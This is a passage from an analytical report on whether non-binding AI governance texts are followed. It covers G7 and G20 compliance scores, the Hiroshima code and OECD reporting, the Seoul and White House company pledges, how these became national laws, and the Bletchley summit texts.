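The group then wrote scoring rules for this promise, which appear in Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). A member earned +1 (full compliance) for at least four strong actions, such as setting up a retraining programme or working with companies to create AI jobs. It earned 0 (partial compliance) for one to three strong actions or at least four weak ones, such as attending a meeting. Anything less earned −1, as did acting against the promise or promoting AI at work with no step towards inclusion.

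France received 0 and the other seven members received +1, so the average was 7 ÷ 8, or +0.88. To turn a score into a percentage, the group adds one, divides by two and multiplies by 100. A score of +1 becomes 100 per cent, −1 becomes 0 per cent, and 0, which a member gets if it has launched a programme but not finished it, becomes 50 per cent. The average for the Apulia promise is therefore 94 per cent.

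The entry for Canada illustrates what can count as compliance. It includes a CAD 79.1 million investment in the telecoms company Ericsson, the launch of an AI safety institute, and grants to technology firms around Ottawa, one of which monitors avalanches with drones. It also includes conversations between the Canadian prime minister and the leaders of Indonesia, South Korea and Japan. Most of these have little to do with equal opportunities. Canada had other programmes that fit better, such as a fund to help smaller firms pay for computing power, but a stricter analyst could reasonably have given Canada 0, which would have made the average 88 per cent.

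The actions counted as compliance also include Canada's signing of the Council of Europe's AI convention in February 2025. A government can therefore earn credit for a non-binding promise by signing a treaty, which makes these scores a poor way to compare binding and non-binding texts.

The United States received a score of +1 for June 2024 to May 2025, although halfway through that period Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with workers' rights among other things. Under the group's rules, cancelling relevant programmes can count against a member. The analysts presumably thought that other American actions outweighed the revocation.

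### What the 92 per cent rests on

The table gives the number of AI promises Kirton counts at each summit and the number the group scored. His average includes no scores for 2024 or 2025.

| Summit | AI promises | What the scored promise asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Retraining for people at risk of being left out | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
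| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | Close digital divides | 94% |
| | | Sustain investment in AI for small firms | 88% |
| | | Adopt AI in energy systems | 88% |

The first four scores add up to 369, and dividing by four gives 92 per cent. Adding the other four leaves the average between 91 and 92 per cent. The group has therefore scored eight of the 105 AI promises that leaders made from 2018 to 2025. (Kirton's own total is 127 because he includes 22 on quantum technology.)

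Some of the high scores were easy to get. Members earned 100 per cent for continuing to explore ways to share research, and again for having ministers start the talks that led to the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI companies. The Charlevoix promise on retraining, the only one of Kirton's four that needed programmes at home, scored lowest. But the three later promises that also needed domestic action scored between 88 and 94 per cent, so there is only weak evidence that such promises score lower.

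The comparison with 78 per cent is more misleading because that average covers the group's whole record, and recent summits have had higher averages. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists averages for all scored promises of 90 per cent for 2021, 96 per cent for 2023 and 92 per cent for 2024. The AI promises of those years scored 94, 100 and 94 per cent. Compared with all promises from the same years, the lead for AI falls from 14 points to between two and four.

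The Kananaskis report came out in June 2026 and covers actions up to 1 June. The overall average was 80 per cent, and the AI promises scored at least 8 points higher. This gap is small, because a single member moving from 0 to +1 changes the score for a promise by about 6 points. On AI for small firms, Japan and the United States received 0 and the other six members received +1. On AI in energy, Japan and the United Kingdom received 0.

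Japan received a partial score even though its government reported plenty of activity. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists measures by which members were carrying out the Kananaskis plan for small firms. The Japanese entry includes 178 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) for AI skills, computing and research, as well as the country's AI Act. The Act matches the promise and may well help small firms, but parliament passed it in May 2025, a month before the leaders met, so the promise cannot have caused its passage.

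*G7 France*, a volume produced for the 2026 summit, reports average compliance of 74 per cent for 22 scored promises across all digital subjects. The yearly figures in the same article are hard to reconcile with that average, since the lowest is 72 per cent and several are above 90. Even so, 22 promises are a broader base than four, and their scores do not suggest that G7 governments are especially diligent about technology.

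### Strong verbs and fixed dates

The group also scores the G20, and its data can be used to test the effect of wording when legal form stays the same. No G20 promise is legally binding, but leaders "pledge" to do some things and only "support" others. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson, 2020) analysed 5,407 scores, each for one member on one promise, covering 277 promises from 2008 to 2018. Its regression controlled for the year and the size of each member's economy.

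Compliance scores were 12.33 per cent higher for promises with strongly binding verbs than for those with weak verbs. If that figure is in percentage points, the difference is equivalent to about five of the G20's twenty members moving from partial to full compliance. Promises with a specific date scored 15.12 per cent lower than those without one. Compliance was 4.4 per cent higher when ministers responsible for the subject also met.

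Together, all these variables explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Kirton and Rapson say this may mean that members' conduct depends mostly on things outside the G20's control, and they warn against treating the results as definitely causal. They still recommend strong language to leaders who want more compliance.

There are two further reasons for caution. All the members' scores on one promise share the same wording, so the sample for a test of wording is closer to the 277 promises than to the 5,407 scores. The article reports no adjustment for this. Leaders also choose their verbs, and they probably say "pledge" where they already have a budget and a plan. Comparing verbs within a single communiqué therefore has the same selection problem as comparing treaties with declarations.

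The lower scores for commitments with deadlines seem to contradict Dinah Shelton's finding that states comply more with specific commitments. Kirton and Rapson attribute the lower scores to deadlines making full compliance harder. An undated promise also gives an analyst more room to count whatever a government did as compliance. A dated promise could therefore change a government's behavior more but score lower, much as Raustiala would expect of a demanding non-binding target.

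In other tests by the Toronto researchers, promises with strong verbs also had higher scores, but the size of the difference varied. The table shows the average score for each group, with the number of promises in brackets.

| Promises tested | Strong verbs | Weak verbs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, climate, 2015–2020 | 77% (7) | 67% (14) | 10 |
| G7, climate, 1985–2020 | 75% (54) | 72% (38) | 3 |
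| G7, all subjects, 1996 | 78% (12) | 60% (9) | 18 |
| G7, all subjects, 2025, interim | 78% (12) | 70% (8) | 8 |

The climate figures come from Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*. Their introduction lists weak verbs among the things that raised G20 compliance, but this is probably a slip, since their analysis, appendix and conclusion all have the opposite. Their other findings conflict more seriously with the general G20 study. Climate promises with deadlines of six months or less scored higher, whereas dated promises in general had scored lower. G7 members complied better when leaders made more climate promises, but G20 members complied better when leaders made fewer. The group had scored only 37 G20 climate promises, so some of these patterns may well be due to chance.

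The 2025 row needs a correction to the coding manual. In a section added in March 2026, Kirton gives promises with weak verbs an average of 35 per cent and notes that ambitious ones did much better. But the formula he gives there halves every weak promise's score as a penalty for low ambition. Without the penalty, the weak promises scored about 70 per cent, and the gap between weak and ambitious promises shrinks from 43 points to 8.

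*Can International Law Improve Compliance with G7 and G20 Health Commitments?* (Millar, 2020) compares health promises that mention a binding instrument, such as the International Health Regulations, with those that mention a non-binding one. The G7 had made 418 health promises by 2018, of which 71 had been scored for compliance. Only one of the 71 mentioned a binding instrument, and it scored 69 per cent. The 23 that mentioned a non-binding instrument averaged 80 per cent. Millar acknowledges that the data are too thin for firm conclusions, and no G20 promise that mentioned a binding instrument had been scored. The study also compares references to law, not legal forms, because a promise that mentions a treaty is still made in a communiqué.

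### Joint statements and chair's summaries

G7 leaders have also varied the kinds of texts they issue. In principle, members should feel more bound by a joint communiqué than by a chair's summary. Canada's two recent summits seem to offer a chance to test this.

The Charlevoix summit ended with a joint communiqué, but Trump, who had left early, withdrew American support for it on Twitter within hours. Kirton places 23 of the 24 AI promises in a separate joint text, the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, and says that Trump fully supported them. The scored promise on retraining comes from this text.

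At Kananaskis, Trump again left early, and Canada issued a chair's summary, which Euronews (2026) describes as an alternative to a general communiqué. The leaders also issued seven joint statements on single subjects. Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, counted 130 promises in the statements and 18 in the summary. Of the AI promises, 47 were in the G7's (2025) Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity and one was in the summary.

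The group did not score the AI promise in the chair's summary. All the AI promises it scored, at both summits, come from texts that the leaders adopted jointly, so the AI scores cannot be used to compare follow-through on the two kinds of text. Charlevoix had the stronger closing document and the lower AI score, 75 per cent against 88 to 94 per cent at Kananaskis, but these scores are for different promises in different years.

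Looking beyond AI adds one case, the Kananaskis promise to explore ways to put maximum pressure on Russia. Judging by its number in the group's list, it appears to be the only scored promise from the chair's summary. It scored 81 per cent, and the other 19 averaged 80 per cent. The United States scored −1 on it, but also on the promise about peace in the Middle East, which was in a joint statement.

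Calling the Kananaskis text a summary may also overstate how much it differed from a communiqué. According to Kirton, the leaders had discussed and agreed it, including its passage on Ukraine. If so, it was closer to a short communiqué than to a host's personal account, and members had little reason to treat it differently.

France returned to joint texts at Evian in June 2026. The leaders issued nine, containing 182 promises by the G7 Research Group's count, on subjects including critical minerals, Ebola and children's online safety. None was specifically about AI, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session, according to the G7 Research Group (2026).

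At Evian, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss further the opportunities and risks of the most advanced models, and recognised the risks that chatbots pose to children. In *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) compared the texts with goals the group had set beforehand and found nothing to match its goal on energy for AI, a subject on which the Kananaskis leaders had made several promises in 2025. Kananaskis produced a detailed AI statement despite its weaker closing document, while Evian's full set of joint texts contained almost no AI content. Compliance scores for Evian are not due until 2027.

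### Promises that produced documents

The clearest follow-through on the leaders' AI texts comes from tasks they gave their own ministers. At Kananaskis they asked for a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year, and energy ministers produced one in Toronto on 30–31 October 2025. The leaders also promised a common blueprint to help small firms adopt AI, which digital ministers published in Montreal on 9 December. The accompanying statement (G7, 2025) presents the work as a response to the leaders' June promises.

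In both cases the leaders' text almost certainly had an effect, since G7 ministers would be very unlikely to have written these documents without being asked. The ministers' meetings already scheduled for that autumn also helped. This fits Shelton's view that specific tasks and follow-up matter, and the prediction that activity clusters around meetings whatever the legal form.

But the result was more non-binding texts. Kirton counts 21 further promises in the work plan, and the blueprint sets out voluntary actions for businesses and governments. G7 compliance scores are not designed to measure whether businesses use AI differently because of these texts, which is much harder to determine.

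### What the scores leave out

Many G7 promises are vague, which makes them easy to keep. The coding manual deals with this partly by excluding statements that cannot be measured and, since March 2026, by applying the penalty for low ambition. Its defenders can also point out that promises with strong verbs have scored higher than those with weak verbs, which would be odd if members did well only by promising little. The two Kananaskis promises on AI adoption give little support to either side, because both scored 88 per cent. The manual classes one as weak because members only had to "sustain" investment, and the other as strong because they had to "adopt" AI in energy systems.

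The scoring rules are also loose about what counts as an act of compliance, as the Canadian entry for 2024 shows. The group does publish the evidence for each score, invite corrections and change scores if new material turns up. An analyst who finds no evidence must give −1, so missing information lowers scores. This rule is a reasonable safeguard against invented compliance, but it does little against long lists of loosely related announcements, which a large government with an active press office can easily supply.

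The most serious problem is that nobody compares the members' conduct with what they would have done anyway. Actions before a summit generally do not count, which removes some of the false credit. But a member that had already done everything it promised gets full marks if it does not reverse course. According to the manual, strict causality "is not required", and an analyst can't assume that the summit caused a decision without tracing how it came about. Kirton's remark that governments go home and do what their leaders promise could therefore be true even if leaders promise what their governments were about to do anyway.

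The scores themselves could still have an effect. At the 2015 summit, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, cited the group's figure of about 80 per cent and noted that Germany had done fairly well, at 87 per cent. A leader who quotes a ranking has some reason to care about the next one. But this is only one leader citing a favorable score, and low-scoring governments have less reason to mention theirs.

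An older study came closer to measuring an effect. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored 209 promises from the economic communiqués of the first fifteen summits, from 1975 to 1989. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999) reports that the average was 0.317 and describes this as roughly a third of what leaders had promised. Their scale ran from −1 to +1, so 0.317 becomes 66 per cent on the Toronto conversion, which is much closer to the 80 per cent for Kananaskis.

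Even 66 per cent is not really comparable with the Toronto scores. Von Furstenberg and Daniels could give any value between −1 and +1, and mostly scored economic outcomes such as inflation and growth. On their scale 0 meant that none of the promised change had happened, whereas on the Toronto scale it means partial compliance. Kokotsis and Daniels warn against comparing the continuous scale directly with the three-point Toronto scale. The old figure therefore can't show whether G7 governments have become more reliable.

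In a second, more useful test, von Furstenberg and Daniels used OECD economic forecasts made close to each summit as a baseline. Suppose the forecast for inflation is 6 per cent and the leaders promise 4. The promise is ambitious, and if inflation turns out to be 5, it has moved halfway from the forecast to the target. If the forecast was already 4, keeping the promise would not show that it had any effect. They rejected the hypothesis that the promises were unambitious and had no effect, although compliance was low. Outcomes can beat a forecast for many reasons, so this result does not prove that the communiqués worked.

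No one publishes comparable forecasts of what governments will do about AI. The nearest substitute would be to apply the Kananaskis scoring rules to rich countries that made no such promise, like Norway or New Zealand. If they also scored about 88 per cent on AI for small firms, that would suggest the leaders' statement had little effect on the G7's score.

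## Codes of conduct and pledges for AI companies

The G7 Research Group scores governments' promises about their own conduct. In a code of conduct for AI companies, governments write the text and leave companies to act on it. Companies may change what they do, and governments may later turn the code into law or treat it as a reason to delay legislation. The main international example is the code that the G7 issued in October 2023 at the end of its Hiroshima AI Process. AI companies have also made pledges in their own names, to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, and researchers have checked those pledges much more closely than the code.

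### Eleven actions for companies

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they issued a statement in which they "welcome" the resulting code of conduct. The Toronto coders do not count that verb as a commitment.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers. They should test for risks before and after release, address weaknesses and misuse found after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt and disclose risk management policies. They should secure their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model. They should also mark AI-generated content, support safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, help develop technical standards,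 and protect personal data and copyright.

Few of these actions are precise enough for an outsider to check. The clearest is that companies should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases". Most of the others include qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible".

Several passages contain the words "organizations commit", which is odd in a text that no organisation signs. The wording probably comes from the White House commitments, which seven American companies had made that July. Each of those eight commitments has a close counterpart among the code's eleven actions, which also cover risk management policies, technical standards and data protection. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, praises the code for building on the July commitments. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima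 AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, adds that the code aligns closely with policies that G7 members already had. So the code was new mainly for companies other than those seven.

The governments said they would review and update the code and develop proposals for monitoring tools. They presented the code as temporary, for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists no revision of the code up to March 2026, but the governments did follow through on monitoring.

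### A reporting system without an audit

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies applied the code. That summer, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included start-ups, universities and auditing firms as well as large technology companies. The finished system opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the code. The OECD is very unlikely to have built it without the G7's request, so the governments' promise almost certainly affected the OECD's work, but its effect on companies is much less clear.

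Each participating organisation answers questions based on the eleven actions, such as how it identifies risks, handles incidents and secures its systems, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An organisation can lose its listing if its report turns out to be inaccurate or its conduct does not match what it reported, but somebody outside the OECD would have to find the problem.

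*How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) points out that a company could fill in the questionnaire with false statements, or describe poor practices truthfully, and still receive the same public recognition as other companies. It suggests that governments require reporting by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council of outside experts review the reports.

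In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an article on the first 20 reports, participants strongly object to any ranking because they think it could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. This is a fair objection in a voluntary system, since a company that dislikes its rank can stop reporting. But without scores or a common format, outsiders will find it hard to tell good practice from a well-written answer. The OECD acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare, because its definition of advanced AI lets in small teams as well as the largest developers. Participants also said that filling in the questionnaire had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff, a modest but believable effect.

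The first reports came out in April 2025, and there were 25 by the end of that year. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications and companies that use them. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms. The OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under it.

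By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published reports from about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that had pledged. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Capgemini were among those that had not filed. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so more may arrive, but it had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September. Another 15 organisations, including Anthropic and Hitachi, filed without being on the list of pledges. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round have reported again. The other nine have gone more than a year without a new report, which is itself a ground for removal under the rules of the pilot for version 2.0.

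| Country of the reporting organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France stands out with ten reporters. Most are small firms rather than frontier developers, and one is RATP, the Paris transport operator. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first round. Companies seem to report when their own government recruits them. Italy is an exception, since it made the code a priority when it chaired the G7 in 2024 but no Italian organisation has reported. However, the reporting system was not finished until 2025, so Italy could not recruit companies for it while it was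 chair.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In this document, a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks, what results would make it add safeguards, and when it would stop. The promise was much more precise than anything in the Hiroshima code because it had named signatories, a specific document and a deadline.

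Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a frontier AI safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. The total has not changed since December 2025. Zhu (2026) still counted twelve developers with frameworks in *Silent Revision* in September 2026.

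Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60 per cent, published frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit opened. The pledge can therefore account for at most nine new frameworks among the seventeen companies that had none. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of the nine would probably have written a framework anyway, because customers were asking about safety and EU law was on its way. Even so, there is better evidence of an effect for this non-binding company pledge than for most AI texts.

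### What is in the frameworks

METR compared the twelve published documents and found that nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that would trigger extra safeguards. Eight include conditions for halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the European non-profit SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because those industries had decades to develop their methods. However, a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so most companies fall well short of what others in the same business already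 put in writing.

The documents are weakest on who decides and by what standard. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most hedge on major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies wrote, so a company with a vague document could still be careful in practice, though an outsider would have no way of knowing.

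Companies can also rewrite the documents. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could find and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He then compared the changes with each company's own account of what it had revised, such as a changelog or a blog post. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company's account did not identify both the commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. If a mention of the general subject is enough, the figure is 30 per cent. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

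The three-quarters figure is higher because it counts a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in another respect. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Some of the weakening may also be a reasonable correction of promises that proved unworkable. Still, the public frameworks of 2026 changed some of the promises made in 2024 as well as adding detail.

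### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most direct measurement of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. Seven companies made commitments to Joe Biden's White House in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

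The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The worst result was for securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies on zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, which can't be right. There were three questions on weights, only five companies scored anything, and none scored on all three, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent.)

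A company that scored zero on securing model weights may still protect them, because the researchers counted only published evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Some signatories hardly develop models. The scoring can also overstate compliance. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and sound, largely because those without image or audio models passed automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84 per cent.

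These scores measure whether companies complied, not whether the pledge changed their behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. That would be the same selection effect, here among signatories to a single text. The White House also did not set up any way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly six months after making such a pledge, partly so that readers can see what they changed because of it. Companies report regularly through the Hiroshima questionnaire, but a description of current practice does not show what a company would have done without the code.

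### Which governments turned them into rules

Japan has gone furthest in bringing the Hiroshima code into domestic policy, through guidance. In April 2024 two ministries issued AI guidelines for businesses that incorporate the Hiroshima principles. The AI Act that parliament passed in 2025 directs the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms and sets no fines. Japanese companies can still ignore the code without breaking the law. Because Japan sponsored the code from the start, Japan's uptake is weak evidence of whether a non-binding text can persuade a reluctant government.

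The European Union's binding rules on AI did not come from the G7 or from Seoul. EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 issued its code and five months before the companies signed in Seoul. The European Parliament had already proposed duties for developers of large models that June. The companies' influence is visible later, in the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet the Act's duties. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. This is essentially the document that companies promised in Seoul, but with stricter instructions, including a requirement to set measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the developer's model has not yet reached.

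The EU code has a different legal position from the Hiroshima code. A company may refuse to sign the EU code, but must then show in some other way that it meets the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the relevant duties took effect in August 2025 and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. A Hiroshima report does not count towards meeting the Act, since under the OECD's disclaimer it is not equivalent to other frameworks.

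In the United States, the Seoul promise became binding on companies through the laws of two states, neither of which took part in the summit. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Congress has passed no comparable federal law.

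In February 2024, before the Seoul pledge, California legislators introduced a bill that would have required AI developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September. A narrower law passed a year later. By then most of the large American developers had published safety frameworks, and the pledge had made the legal duty easier for them to accept.

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks and to set up a system for managing safety incidents. The law resembles the promises companies made at the summit, but Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years, so the summit influenced a few clauses at most.

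In China, binding law came before company pledges. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have needed a security assessment and registration. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, and an updated version in July 2025 extended the commitments to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think that the binding rules mainly address content and security, not catastrophic risk, so the pledges cover matters that the law largely does not regulate. Three of the six Seoul signatories with no framework (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese.

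### What the Friends Group did

Japan also sought support for the Hiroshima process from governments outside the G7. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 with about 49 countries and regions, and the group had 66 members by March 2026. Members declare support for the spirit of the process but take on no duties.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026. According to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 34 of the 66 members took part, nine of them at ministerial level. In the resulting action plan, the Friends Group (2026) promised workshops, seminars and studies of how the code fits with other frameworks. The plan names only Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt as leading any of this work. Singapore and Japan will compare the code with the AI governance guide of the Association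 of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and Thailand will host a workshop on the OECD's policy toolkit.

Companies and other organisations lead most of the remaining entries, some of which describe work they had already done. Anthropic's entry includes a safety results website it already maintains, and Autodesk's includes transparency cards it has already published. A preparatory school in South Korea will write a working paper on how the code might apply to schools. No member promised to legislate, to require reports from its companies or to use the code in public purchasing.

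The workshops may be useful to small administrations, whose officials might later draw on what they learn about the code. But governments have had to give up nothing to join, so the growth from 49 to 66 members is uptake and only weak evidence of what they will do. Organisations from only eleven countries have filed a Hiroshima report in either round.

### Groundwork for law, or a way to postpone it

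The G7 and the White House both presented their texts as stopgaps. The companies told the White House that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. On this view, a code lets companies practice and helps legislators see which requirements are workable. Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. METR introduced the idea in 2023, companies began publishing them voluntarily that September, and the EU, California and New York later based rules on them.

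CAIDP, which campaigns for binding AI law, fears that governments will settle for voluntary commitments. In June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable rules. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Canada's experience is consistent with a voluntary code delaying a law, but doesn't clearly show it. The government issued a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 while its AI bill was before parliament. The bill died in January 2025 because the parliamentary session ended, and that June the new AI minister said that Canada would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone. The minister's reluctance fitted a general shift towards adopting AI faster. To show that a code delayed a law, one would need a government that was ready to legislate and held back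 because the code existed.

The evidence favours a limited form of the groundwork view. The pledges shaped what the rules required where legislators already wanted rules, but there is little sign that they made legislators want to regulate. Law also seems to have changed the companies' behaviour more than the pledges did. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". According to Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), even the first Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

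California law requires AI companies to comply with their own frameworks, but each company writes most of its framework and can rewrite it. After a material change, the company has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. Zhu objects that the justification need only explain why the framework changed, not list what changed, so a weaker promise can still go unnoticed. He wants the law to require a list of every changed commitment. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up comparison with each revision of its main safety policy, while xAI has published four revisions with no account of the changes.

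## Bletchley: a signed declaration beside chair's statements

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 issued its code of conduct, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK, as chair, also issued a statement about a scientific report, another about testing AI models, and a longer summary of the meeting. None of these texts is binding. They come from the same meeting and involve many of the same governments, so comparing a declaration with a chair's statement is somewhat easier than usual. But the texts set very different tasks, so form is not the only difference between them.

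### What each text promised

The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Governments agreed that "frontier AI", meaning mainly the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate, to support an international network of research on AI safety, and to build "risk-based policies" at home. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The only sentence with a date is "We look forward to meeting again in 2024". No government took on a task of its own, and the text includes nothing about a scientific report or a safety institute.

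The chair's statement on the report was far more exact than the Declaration. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) names Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair of a review of existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK would provide the secretariat, the countries at the summit would send representatives to an advisory panel, and the report would come out before the next summit. It would make no policy recommendations. The statement records that the countries at Bletchley had "agreed to support" these plans. It lists Mexico among them, which the Declaration does not, so on paper the less formal text had slightly broader support.

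The statement on testing came from a smaller session of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China did not attend. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of testing the next generation of models together. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own testing capacity, and "will plan to" share results. The companies accepted a responsibility to test for safety, but in this text they did not promise anyone access to a model. The only concrete item was the AI Safety Institute, which the UK had launched as its contribution. Its first milestone was to have evaluations ready for models due in 2024.

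Later accounts made the wording firmer. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described governments that "plan" to invest as having "committed" to do so, still depending on their circumstances. It also stated that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. By 3 November, Axios had turned the plan into a commitment in its headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

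It is just as hard to tell how firmly governments backed the report. At different points in the Chair's Summary they "agreed to support" it, "welcomed" it, and were "pleased to commit to working together" on it.

Some governments were less enthusiastic than the chair's account suggests. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute. Australia's deputy prime minister said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Singapore went further than most and agreed to a partnership between a named Singaporean agency and the institute.

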